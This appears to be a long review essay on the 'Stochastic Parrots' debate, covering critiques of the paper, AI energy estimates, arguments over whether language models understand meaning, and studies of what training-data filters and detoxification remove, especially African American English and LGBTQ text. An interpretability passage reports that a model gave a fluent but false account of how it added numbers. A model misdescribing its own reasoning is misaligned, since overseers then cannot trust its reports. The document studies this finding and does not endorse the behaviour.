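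Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why. Some employees suspected Google was protecting technology used in its search engine, while others thought rival teams resented the intrusion. Dean later apologised for the company's lack of sensitivity. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, a co-author listed on the paper under a pseudonym, and accused her of removing confidential documents. Outside reviewers accepted the paper for a conference.

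None of this shows whether the paper was right. The published version contains a reply to Dean's complaint about bias research, arguing that no set of tests can find every bias. His complaint about efficiency turned out to have more merit.

### Is size the problem?

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, made a more careful objection in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). He agreed with most of the paper by Bender et al. and urged people to read it, but thought the question in its title was the wrong one. Small models can also learn prejudice from bad data, and they are no easier to interpret. If people believe the danger lies in size, they may trust small models that deserve no more trust than large ones.

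Goldberg also denied that size determines energy use, and figures from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, support this. Training GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, while training Google's Switch Transformer, which had 1.5 trillion, took 179. The larger model used about a seventh of the energy because it activated only 0.1% of its parameters for each token.

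Gebru replied on social media that "size" in the paper included the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset is not automatically diverse or good, and that if developers could collect a lot of high-quality text, there would be no reason to expect it to be worse than a small amount.

This is a strong point, but Goldberg overstated it by writing that none of the paper's concerns is about model size. Bender and colleagues say a dataset should be no larger than its makers can document. They also cite evidence that larger models leak more personal information from their training text, and a model that costs more to train is harder to keep up to date. A reader commenting on the essay added that researchers could probably work out how a model with 100 parameters functioned, while very large models need expensive hardware even to run. Some harms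 therefore grow with model size, but the ones that matter most for filtering depend on what is in the data.

Small datasets also have a drawback for marginalised groups, because they may include few or none of their members. Another reader, Roman Werpachowski, gave the example of a German credit dataset that researchers often use to study fairness, which has only 1,000 entries. About 60,000 of Germany's roughly 83 million people are Sorbs, a Slavic minority. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain 0.7 Sorbs on average, and about half of such samples would contain none. A sample of a million would contain about 700.

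Bender and colleagues could reply that their approach does not rely on random samples. Public health researchers, as Werpachowski noted, recruit extra people from small groups, and a developer could seek out Sorbian writing in the same way. That works for groups the developer has thought of, but a larger collection may also include writing from groups nobody thought of, if the crawler finds it and the filters leave it in.

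### Should a model reflect its data?

Goldberg also called the paper one-sided. On Goldberg's reading, Bender and colleagues want models to write as people ought to write, and don't admit that others may reasonably want a model of how people actually write. Goldberg described the paper's outlook as North American and left-leaning.

Several of the examples concern slurs. A toxicity classifier built on a model that had never seen a slur would fail to recognise abuse. Historians who use models to study old texts need the prejudices left in. Novelists write characters who use slurs, and the Wu-Tang Clan use the n-word in their lyrics. Goldberg would rather restrict what a particular product may say than remove words from the underlying language model. For similar reasons, Meta's developers later did little to filter toxicity from the training data of Llama 2, a 2023 model, partly to make it more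 useful for detecting hate speech and partly to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups.

Readers objected that Goldberg had treated web text as if it represented the world. One pointed out that GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent, and asked who would want such a model except someone studying online prejudice. Goldberg replied that "data" had referred only to the text a model is trained on, not to the world. A model trained on Reddit should reflect how people write on Reddit, Goldberg argued, and whether that is useful depends on the purpose. Goldberg also conceded that current models do not reflect even their own data accurately, because they tend to exaggerate what is common and neglect what is rare.

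That concession matters for marginalised groups because text by a small group is rare almost by definition. A model could under-represent these groups even if the filters had kept every page.

Bender and colleagues probably don't hold the view Goldberg attacked. They object that C4's blocklist removes text in which people reclaim slurs, which would make little sense if they wanted models to know no slurs at all. A day after publishing, Goldberg acknowledged that their section on harms could be read as a list of risks to consider rather than a rule for every model. On that reading, Goldberg and Bender et al. largely agree about blocklists. They still differ over who should act, because Goldberg would leave most of the correction to whoever builds the final product.

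Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science, was much more hostile. His essay *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) criticised a draft that had circulated in December 2020, before publication. Lissack had already said publicly that Gebru's departure from Google was appropriate, and his only connection with the company was as a customer. He credited the draft with raising important questions about opaque models and public misunderstanding, but accused it of presenting advocacy as research.

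Lissack lists twelve unstated assumptions that the draft supposedly relies on. They include the claims that an action is fair only if it also benefits the most marginalised people, that nothing can offset an environmental cost, and that suitable experts exist to choose the training data. A reader who shares all twelve will find the conclusions natural, but other readers will want to see costs weighed against benefits. Lissack argues that the draft lists harms "as if benefits did not matter".

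This description is partly unfair to the published paper. Bender and colleagues call it a critical overview of risks, discuss renewable energy and carbon offsets, and consider what Deaf people might lose if work on large models slowed. But they never estimate the benefits or compare them with the harms, so part of the complaint is justified. The comparison with Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented his data, is unfair because Lissack does not accuse Bender and colleagues of inventing anything.

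Lissack's most useful point about curation is that whoever selects the text also decides what a model will never see. Invoking Galileo, Lissack warns that unusual ideas may disappear and that a model trained on approved text could restrict what scientists say to each other. Bender and colleagues propose curation mainly to include people whom the web leaves out, which is close to the opposite of censorship, and they recommend consulting the people a system affects. But they do not explain who settles disagreements among those people, for instance when some gay readers want the f-slur in the data and others do not. Using an automatic filter also settles such disagreements, usually without anyone knowing.

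### What the energy figures now show

Dean's complaint about efficiency is relevant to the best-known number in Bender et al.'s environmental argument, Emma Strubell's estimate that an automatic search for a better translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021, a month after Bender et al.'s paper appeared, Patterson, Dean and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a correction based on records of the actual search.

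Google's researchers tested candidate designs on a small version of the task and scaled up only the best. Strubell's team had assumed that the search tested every candidate at full size, so their estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, which would have emitted about 15 tonnes. Google's chips and data centre were more efficient than average, so the search actually emitted 3.2 tonnes, making the estimate 88 times too high. Patterson and colleagues accept that an outsider could easily have missed the use of a small task in the original description.

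They also calculated the emissions of five large models from the energy each used in training. GPT-3 trained for 355 hours on 10,000 processors that drew an average of 330 watts each, and the data centre's overhead added 10%, for a total of about 1.29 million kilowatt-hours. At the US average of 0.429 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tonnes, as much as three return flights of a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. The figure that Bender and colleagues borrowed was far too high for the search it described, and about half the emissions of GPT-3, the largest model they discussed in detail.

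In *Misinformation by Omission*, which Strubell co-wrote, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) criticise journalists for turning the 284-tonne estimate into a claim that training any AI model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes. Most training runs emit far less, but some later models have emitted much more. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, about 40 times the disputed estimate.

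Bender and colleagues had asked developers to report such figures, and for a few years more of them did. According to Luccioni and colleagues, 10% of notable models released in 2022 came with some direct information about energy or emissions. Disclosure then fell as models became commercial products. In May 2025, 84% of use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, went to models whose makers had disclosed nothing that outsiders could use to estimate their environmental impact.

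Supporters of large models expected greater efficiency to solve the problem of training emissions. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that better designs, chips and energy sources had cut the emissions from training a model of a given quality by a factor of 747 in four years. Judging by the figure for Llama 3, however, developers used much of the saving to build larger models.

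The same thing has happened with electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and that use by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The agency projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. A video or a long task for an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

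The IEA estimates that AI could also save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if industries widely adopt well-documented uses, though many of these uses have little to do with language models. Luccioni and colleagues are sceptical of the better-known claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10%, which they trace to a consulting firm's experience with its own clients.

Dean was right that Bender and colleagues relied on a poor estimate and said too little about efficiency, but they were right that total energy use would be a serious matter. In 2035, all data centres are projected to emit about 2% as much as the electricity sector, too little to make language models a leading cause of floods in Sudan. The unfairness that the paper describes, in which poor countries suffer from emissions that mostly serve rich ones, still applies to that 2%.

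### Do language models understand anything?

The claim that language models work without reference to meaning has faced the hardest test, because the models have changed so much. In a philosophical reply, *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Unicorn", for example, refers to nothing that exists, and people understand it through its connections with horses, horns and legends. A model could learn many such connections from text. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that knowing what kind of data a model was trained on is not enough to tell whether it has meanings, and that one has to look at how its internal states relate to each other.

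This challenges the premise that prediction from text gives a learner no evidence about meaning. It does not fully answer Bender and Koller, whose definition of meaning includes a speaker's purposes as well as physical objects and so can account for talk about unicorns. Bender has since offered another thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Thai is shut in a library that contains only Thai books, without pictures or translations. Bender argues that this person could never learn what the books mean. A reader who recognised one book as a translation of a familiar one could begin to work out the meaning, but only by using knowledge from outside the library.

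Most people would probably share that intuition, but it concerns a human reader, and researchers can examine a model directly. Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a small model to predict the next move in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. From form alone, the model developed something like a board. The researchers found that its internal numbers encoded which squares held which pieces, and when they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position.

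Charles Jin and Martin Rinard found something similar in a model trained on short programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The model came to represent the robot's situation partway through a program, although its training text never described these intermediate situations. This resembles Bender and Koller's example of a model trained on Java code, except that each Karel program came with examples of inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller allow can supply some meaning.

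An Othello board is much simpler than the world. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then reached Austin. When the researchers replaced this representation with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. When writing rhyming verse, the model often selected a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it.

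Some of the same study's findings support the sceptics. The method produced a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. When they asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, although it had used a different one internally. This fluent but wrong explanation is close to what Bender and colleagues warned about.

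The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. The conjecture had been open for more than twenty years. It implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. Aaronson also describes OpenAI's proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

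Bender and colleagues attributed high test scores to accidental clues in the tests. That explanation cannot apply to an open problem, which has no known answer for a clue to reveal. Describing a new construction as pieces of training text joined according to probability is also uninformative. The parrot comparison has failed as a prediction about what language models could achieve, and so has the suggestion that work on ever larger models was leading research away from systems that can reason.

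Mathematics is also the subject in which a system can do the most with form alone. A program can check a proof by applying rules to symbols, without knowing what anyone meant by them. Developers also often train models on problems with checkable answers, which gives the models information that plain text prediction does not. Someone who follows Bender and Koller's definition can therefore accept the proofs and still deny that the model has communicative intent. But this is now a narrow claim about intentions, and no longer a basis for predicting what a model will be unable to do.

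Bender maintains her position in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a mixture of unrelated technologies. They also argue that any sense in a chatbot's answer comes from the reader. The book appeared before the proofs of 2026 and does not address them. It is hard to see how a reader could have supplied the content of a proof that no reader had been able to find.

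### What the argument about bias would lose

If the claim about understanding is false, the argument about bias loses its best reason for doubting that technology can fix the problem. A system that only tracks which words occur together has no sound basis for telling the gay essayist's affectionate use of the f-slur from the schoolboy's insult, but one that can represent who is speaking, to whom and why might be able to. Developers could then use a language model instead of a blocklist to assess each page, and might discard far fewer harmless pages.

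Arguing against larger models on behalf of marginalised people would also become harder, because they would have more to lose if development stopped. A model that can find new mathematics can presumably also help a Deaf student with a transcript, or explain an official letter to someone who speaks little of the local language. Anyone who wants to halt development because of its harms would have to count these benefits too.

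However, a system that understands language can still be unfair. People understand language and are often prejudiced, and researchers have found prejudice against speakers of AAE in larger models too. A capable model that has learned a prejudice may express it less openly or justify it more plausibly. A model's ability to understand the essay also doesn't help if a filter discards the essay before training.

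## Whose text training-data filters remove

Bender and colleagues argued that filters weaken the influence of marginalised people on training data, but they had no count of the pages lost. Other researchers have since counted what filters remove from public datasets, and found that C4's blocklist discarded a disproportionate amount of text connected with Black, Hispanic and LGBTQ people. They also found that C4 would have contained very little African American English even without the blocklist. Quality filters, which discard far more text, sometimes favour groups that other filters put at a disadvantage.

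### C4 with and without its blocklist

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) made the first detailed count in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Their team included William Agnew, who had noticed "twink" on the list, and Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors. The team published C4 both with and without the blocklist applied, so anyone could see what the list had removed.

C4's filter used a word list compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. The list includes "sex", "porn", the f-slur and a form of the n-word that some Black speakers have reclaimed. A search engine that never suggests "sex" can still find pages about sex education, but C4's filter removed every document containing the word.

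The blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that remained. A longer document has more chances to contain a listed word, so a long article on any subject is more likely to be removed than a short advertisement.

To find out what the removed documents were about, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the other clusters consisted of hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, video games and baby care.

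They then searched for 22 groups of identity terms and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal, using a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ P(removed, if the document contains the term) / P(removed) ]

A value above zero means that the filter removes documents containing the term more often than average. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. "Heterosexual" was among them, so the list seems to filter out discussion of sexuality in general. This still affects gay people more, because straight people rarely have a reason to name their orientation.

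A hand check of 50 removed documents partly supports both sides. It found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several concerned same-sex marriage or dating. With so few documents, either figure could easily be wrong by ten points or more. But if they are roughly right, the list removed about 0.6 harmless documents mentioning "gay" for every offensive or sexual one, and about 0.3 for "lesbian". By the earlier condition for worthwhile filtering, d/c > L/R, the list would be justified on these pages even if keeping a bad page did somewhat less damage than losing a good one. This assumes that every sexual page is harmful, which a gay novelist or a sexual health clinic would dispute.

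Finally, Dodge and colleagues looked at dialect. They could not find out the race of each page's author and thought it ethically questionable to guess, so they estimated the variety of English instead. They used a model that Su Lin Blodgett and two co-authors had built from US census data on race and ethnicity and 60 million tweets with known locations. It calculates the probability that a text belongs to each of four categories: AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English and "other". They gave each document the most probable label.

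The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled AAE and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of the White-aligned documents and 7.2% of the rest. Bender and colleagues had mentioned the racial slurs on the list, but their example of its harm was the removal of LGBTQ text, and they did not predict such a large gap between dialects.

### How much AAE there was to lose

A loss of 42% sounds as if it should have transformed the corpus, but C4 had very little AAE to begin with. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same dialect model to 12 public corpora. In C4 they counted 447,032 AAE documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The list therefore removed 166,428 documents, or 37%, slightly less than Dodge and colleagues had found. The share of all documents changed much less:

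- Without the blocklist: 447,032 / 395 million = 0.113%
- With the blocklist: 280,604 / 365 million = 0.077% (which both papers print as 0.07%)

If C4's builders had dropped the blocklist, about one document in 900 would have been in AAE instead of one in 1,300.

A fair share is hard to estimate because speakers of AAE often write in other varieties. If it were 1%, a figure invented for illustration, the share would already have fallen by a factor of nine before the blocklist was applied. The blocklist reduced it by a further factor of 1.5.

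Most of the shortage therefore arose earlier, though not necessarily when the pages were collected. C4's builders had already cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million with other rules. For example, they discarded documents with fewer than five sentences and kept only those that a language classifier rated at least 99% likely to be English. Either rule could have removed AAE, but neither team measured whether it did.

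RedPajama-v2 provides better evidence about collection because its developers filtered it relatively little. It had the highest share of AAE of any corpus that Deas and colleagues examined, but that share was only 0.18%.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.08% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
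| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The bottom row shows that a strict enough quality filter can affect the share of AAE as much as collection does, although the blocklist has less effect than either. FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational, and its share of AAE is about one-thirtieth of FineWeb's. Deas and colleagues included it as a baseline because textbooks and encyclopaedias are rarely written in AAE, but a developer who trained only on FineWeb-Edu would still have removed nearly all of the AAE.

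Collection also affects English speakers outside the United States. Of the 175,000 C4 pages that Dodge and colleagues checked, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. The true gap is probably smaller, because a Nigerian site may well rent space on an American server.

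### Are the documents really in AAE?

All these figures depend on a dialect model trained on tweets, which makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native AAE speakers with some linguistics training to judge 1,054 documents that the model had labelled as AAE.

| Probability of AAE, according to the model | Documents in C4 | Annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
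| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The higher the probability of AAE the model assigned to a document, the less often the annotators agreed that it contained AAE. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. About 42% of the documents in the table contained AAE, weighted by the number of documents in each row. The annotators did not check any of the other 220,000 or so documents, which had a probability below 0.5. The true share of AAE in C4 may therefore be well under 0.08%.

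This problem affects the comparison between the two versions of C4 less than it affects the counts. The annotators found AAE more often in the documents that the blocklist had removed than in those it had kept, so the loss of genuine AAE was probably greater than 37%. For example, if 50% of the removed documents and 40% of the kept ones were genuine AAE, the blocklist removed 43% of the genuine AAE documents. The blocklist also changed the mix of grammatical features. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "He nice", was the most common AAE feature in C4 before the blocklist was applied and much less prominent afterwards.

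Text with AAE features doesn't always come from people who speak AAE. The annotators thought that 51% of such texts in C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others were companies' social media posts imitating Black slang. About 12% of the documents labelled AAE shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are a real part of Black culture, but they differ from the way most people talk to a doctor or a chatbot.

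The annotators also considered 28.9% of the AAE texts left in C4 inappropriate for a language model to write, and said that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher among the texts that the blocklist had removed, so it partly worked as developers intended. The exact percentages are unreliable, because the three annotators often disagreed despite having similar training. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.19 on appropriateness and -0.02 on stereotypes. A blocklist has much less information than they did for judging whether an AAE text is demeaning.

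### What quality filters prefer

Bender and colleagues had complained that nobody knew what GPT-3's quality filter removed besides unintelligible pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. They chose these newspapers because they could match each school with public data on its students and its area.

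Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban places. Each effect was modest. For instance, articles from an area with 17 percentage points more college graduates scored about one point higher on a scale from 0 to 100. But the effects add up, as a comparison of two hypothetical schools shows.

| | School A | School B | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
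| Rural population of the county | 0% | 100% | 6.9 |
| Adults with a degree | 60% | 15% | 2.7 |
| Median home value | $800,000 | $100,000 | 3.0 |
| Students | 2,000 | 250 | 1.8 |
| Total | | | 14.4 |

These characteristics explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. When Gururangan and colleagues added race to the analysis, the proportions of Black and Hispanic students made no significant difference. This is evidence against the filter penalising Black writers as such, but we can't infer much from it about AAE, which students may well avoid in a school newspaper.

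Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The gay essayist in the earlier example would lose points for writing about himself. Accuracy did not raise scores, since articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones, and some false stories about Covid-19 scored above 90.

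Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. Several quality filters in effect filtered by subject. Simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, such as minimum lengths and limits on repetition, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law, and 42% of pages by jewellery designers but 16% of those by counsellors. Many of the pages that scored badly were lists of products or relied on pictures.

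The differences by region were smaller, with the same rules removing 31% of pages from sites in Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Language filters also discarded some English pages from countries where people mix English with other languages. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because people seldom state them on the kind of pages studied, and a program trying to infer them could easily be wrong.

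Deas and colleagues took two equal-sized sets of documents from RedPajama-v2. The dialect model rated each document in the first set at least 80% likely to be African American English, and each document in the second at least 80% likely to be White-aligned. Of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they tested, 13 gave the White-aligned documents a higher average score.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the annotators had found AAE features in less than a third of the C4 documents at that level of probability. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAE" documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a good filter ought to score badly. In a second test, Deas and colleagues used transcripts of conversations between speakers of AAE, along with tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations above the tweets and lyrics, so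 natural AAE did comparatively well. However, Deas and colleagues had no White-aligned conversations for comparison, and such transcripts are rare on the web. They suggest that the choice of sources may influence the share of AAE more than filters do.

Two of the three exceptions in the first test were filters that used Wikipedia as a model of good writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, argues that filters based on Wikipedia mainly preserve standard American English and filter out minority dialects, which is a common explanation of the bias. The two exceptions fit this explanation poorly. But perhaps pages full of musicians' names resemble encyclopaedia articles about musicians, in which case the exceptions are weak evidence about dialect.

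*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewording a text in Wikipedia's style raises its score from a classifier meant to detect educational value. A grandmother's account of how to treat a burn could therefore score lower because of its grammar, even if the advice is sound. Quality filters probably put AAE at a disadvantage, but nobody has yet shown how large the effect is on text that AAE speakers actually wrote.

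Even a small disadvantage can have a large effect if a filter keeps very little text. An example of a small disadvantage is when two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the steps that produce DCLM-Baseline leave 2.1% of the original text, partly because they also remove duplicates.

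| Share of the first group's pages kept | Share of the second group's pages kept | Second group's rate relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 76% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 46% |

The second group loses about a quarter of its relative share under a lenient filter and more than half under a strict one, even though both groups' pages keep the same scores. The modest effects that Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 could therefore matter more in datasets built today.

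### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied the people mentioned in documents, whereas the dialect studies concern the people who write them. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from a 2024 crawl, found the names of people who have entries in Wikidata, a public database, and recorded each person's gender and origin. They classed origin as "Western" or "post-colonial", and the post-colonial group included minorities such as African Americans. They applied seven filters and counted the mentions that each one removed.

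| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
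| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

In most cases, word lists and toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women than of men, partly because of pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer may want to remove sentences about pornographic actors, but if those sentences supply many of a dataset's mentions of women, removing them reduces how often the dataset mentions women unless someone adds other text about women.

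Two results might surprise critics of filtering. C4's blocklist removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender. Both quality filters also removed more mentions of men than of women, and the OpenWebText filter did so by a wide margin.

These quality filters also changed the balance between men and women much more than the blocklist did. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. C4's blocklist would reduce this to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. As with AAE, most of the imbalance existed before filtering, although Wikidata has more entries for men and so exaggerates it. The study counted the sentences that C4's blocklist would flag, but C4's builders discarded whole documents, so the actual losses from the blocklist would have been greater.

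Quality filters are no substitute for filters against abuse. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. The remaining text was therefore slightly more toxic on average than the original text. This result weakens the case for quality filters as protection for marginalised groups.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended the comparison to words such as "woman" and "transgender". C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. Hatebase flagged slightly fewer transgender mentions than cisgender ones, and Dolma's toxicity classifier showed little difference.

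These percentages are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. They do not measure how often the blocklist flags sentences about transgender people in ordinary text. Suppose that a crawl contains 1,000 sentences about each group, and that at least one filter flags 100 of the transgender sentences and 300 of the cisgender ones. At the published rates, the blocklist would flag 77 transgender sentences and about 146 cisgender ones, almost twice as many. In a real crawl, it may well flag transgender sentences more often, but the published rates are not enough to determine whether it does.

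Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged, including a remark about a drag queen in a film who seemed to be based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the students saw more doubtful cases than they would in a typical sample. Their judgments suggest that filters often make mistakes on such cases, but don't show how many of all flagged sentences are harmless.

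### Filters that outsiders cannot test

Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's blocklist because, unusually, they had the corpus both before and after it was applied. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering after a period of fuller documentation. Several reports, including those on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, did not mention any filter for harmful content. In its report on Gemma, Google mentioned rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" but did not specify which ones.

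Unusually, the developers of Dolma, an open corpus, published their filters and tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. For most commercial models, only the developer can find out what share of the pages in African American English a filter removed.

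## What filtering and safety training do to a model

Filtering a model's training text might make it produce less abuse, handle some people's language less well, or behave much as before. The number of pages removed does not show which of these happens, so researchers have compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. They have also compared models before and after detoxification, which is any method that makes a language model produce less toxic text. Two early studies of the effects on marginalised groups date from 2021, when models were far weaker than today's.

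### The experiments of 2021

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues detoxified OpenAI's GPT-2 using four methods, all of which relied on the same collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

- Further training: they went on training the model, but only on non-toxic comments, so that it would forget toxic language.
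- Steering with a classifier: they trained a toxicity classifier to read the model's internal numbers. As the model wrote, the method repeatedly adjusted those numbers in whichever direction lowered the toxicity score.
- Steering with a second model: a smaller language model learned from the comments and calculated its own probabilities for the next word. The method combined these with the main model's probabilities.
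- Choosing among drafts: the model wrote ten continuations of a prompt, and a classifier picked the least toxic.

Xu and colleagues then measured the side effects with perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gave the tokens that actually occurred the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp[ −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n ]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely tokens. Ideally, detoxification would raise perplexity on toxic text and leave it unchanged on everything else.

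Detoxification sharply raised perplexity on toxic tweets, but it also raised it on harmless ones, and unevenly. Steering with a classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose more on African American English (AAE) than on White-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE, and strong steering with a second model raised that ratio to almost 400.

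The figure of 400 probably exaggerates the practical damage. At that method's default strength, perplexity became nearly infinite on all the text, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison. They also prompted the detoxified models and plain GPT-2 with the first halves of 50 tweets in each variety, and asked crowdworkers to compare the results. All four methods reduced toxicity. Quality fell more after AAE prompts, mainly because the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

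Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations, which are patterns in the labelled examples that are unrelated to what the label is supposed to mean. Annotators who don't know AAE often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minority groups. A method that steers a model away from text labelled toxic will also steer it away from AAE and from words like "gay". This explanation is plausible and fits other research on the labels, but the team did not confirm it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels.

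GPT-2 had learned from African American English before anyone detoxified it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested the effect of removing text before training. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4, each time discarding the documents that scored above a chosen toxicity threshold on Perspective API.

| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Harmless prompts that led to toxic text | Loss on the least toxic pages | Loss on the most toxic pages |
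|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

A prompt counts as leading to toxic text if at least one of its 25 continuations scored above 0.5. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the strictest filter multiplied perplexity by about 2.5 on the most toxic pages and by 1.2 on the least toxic.

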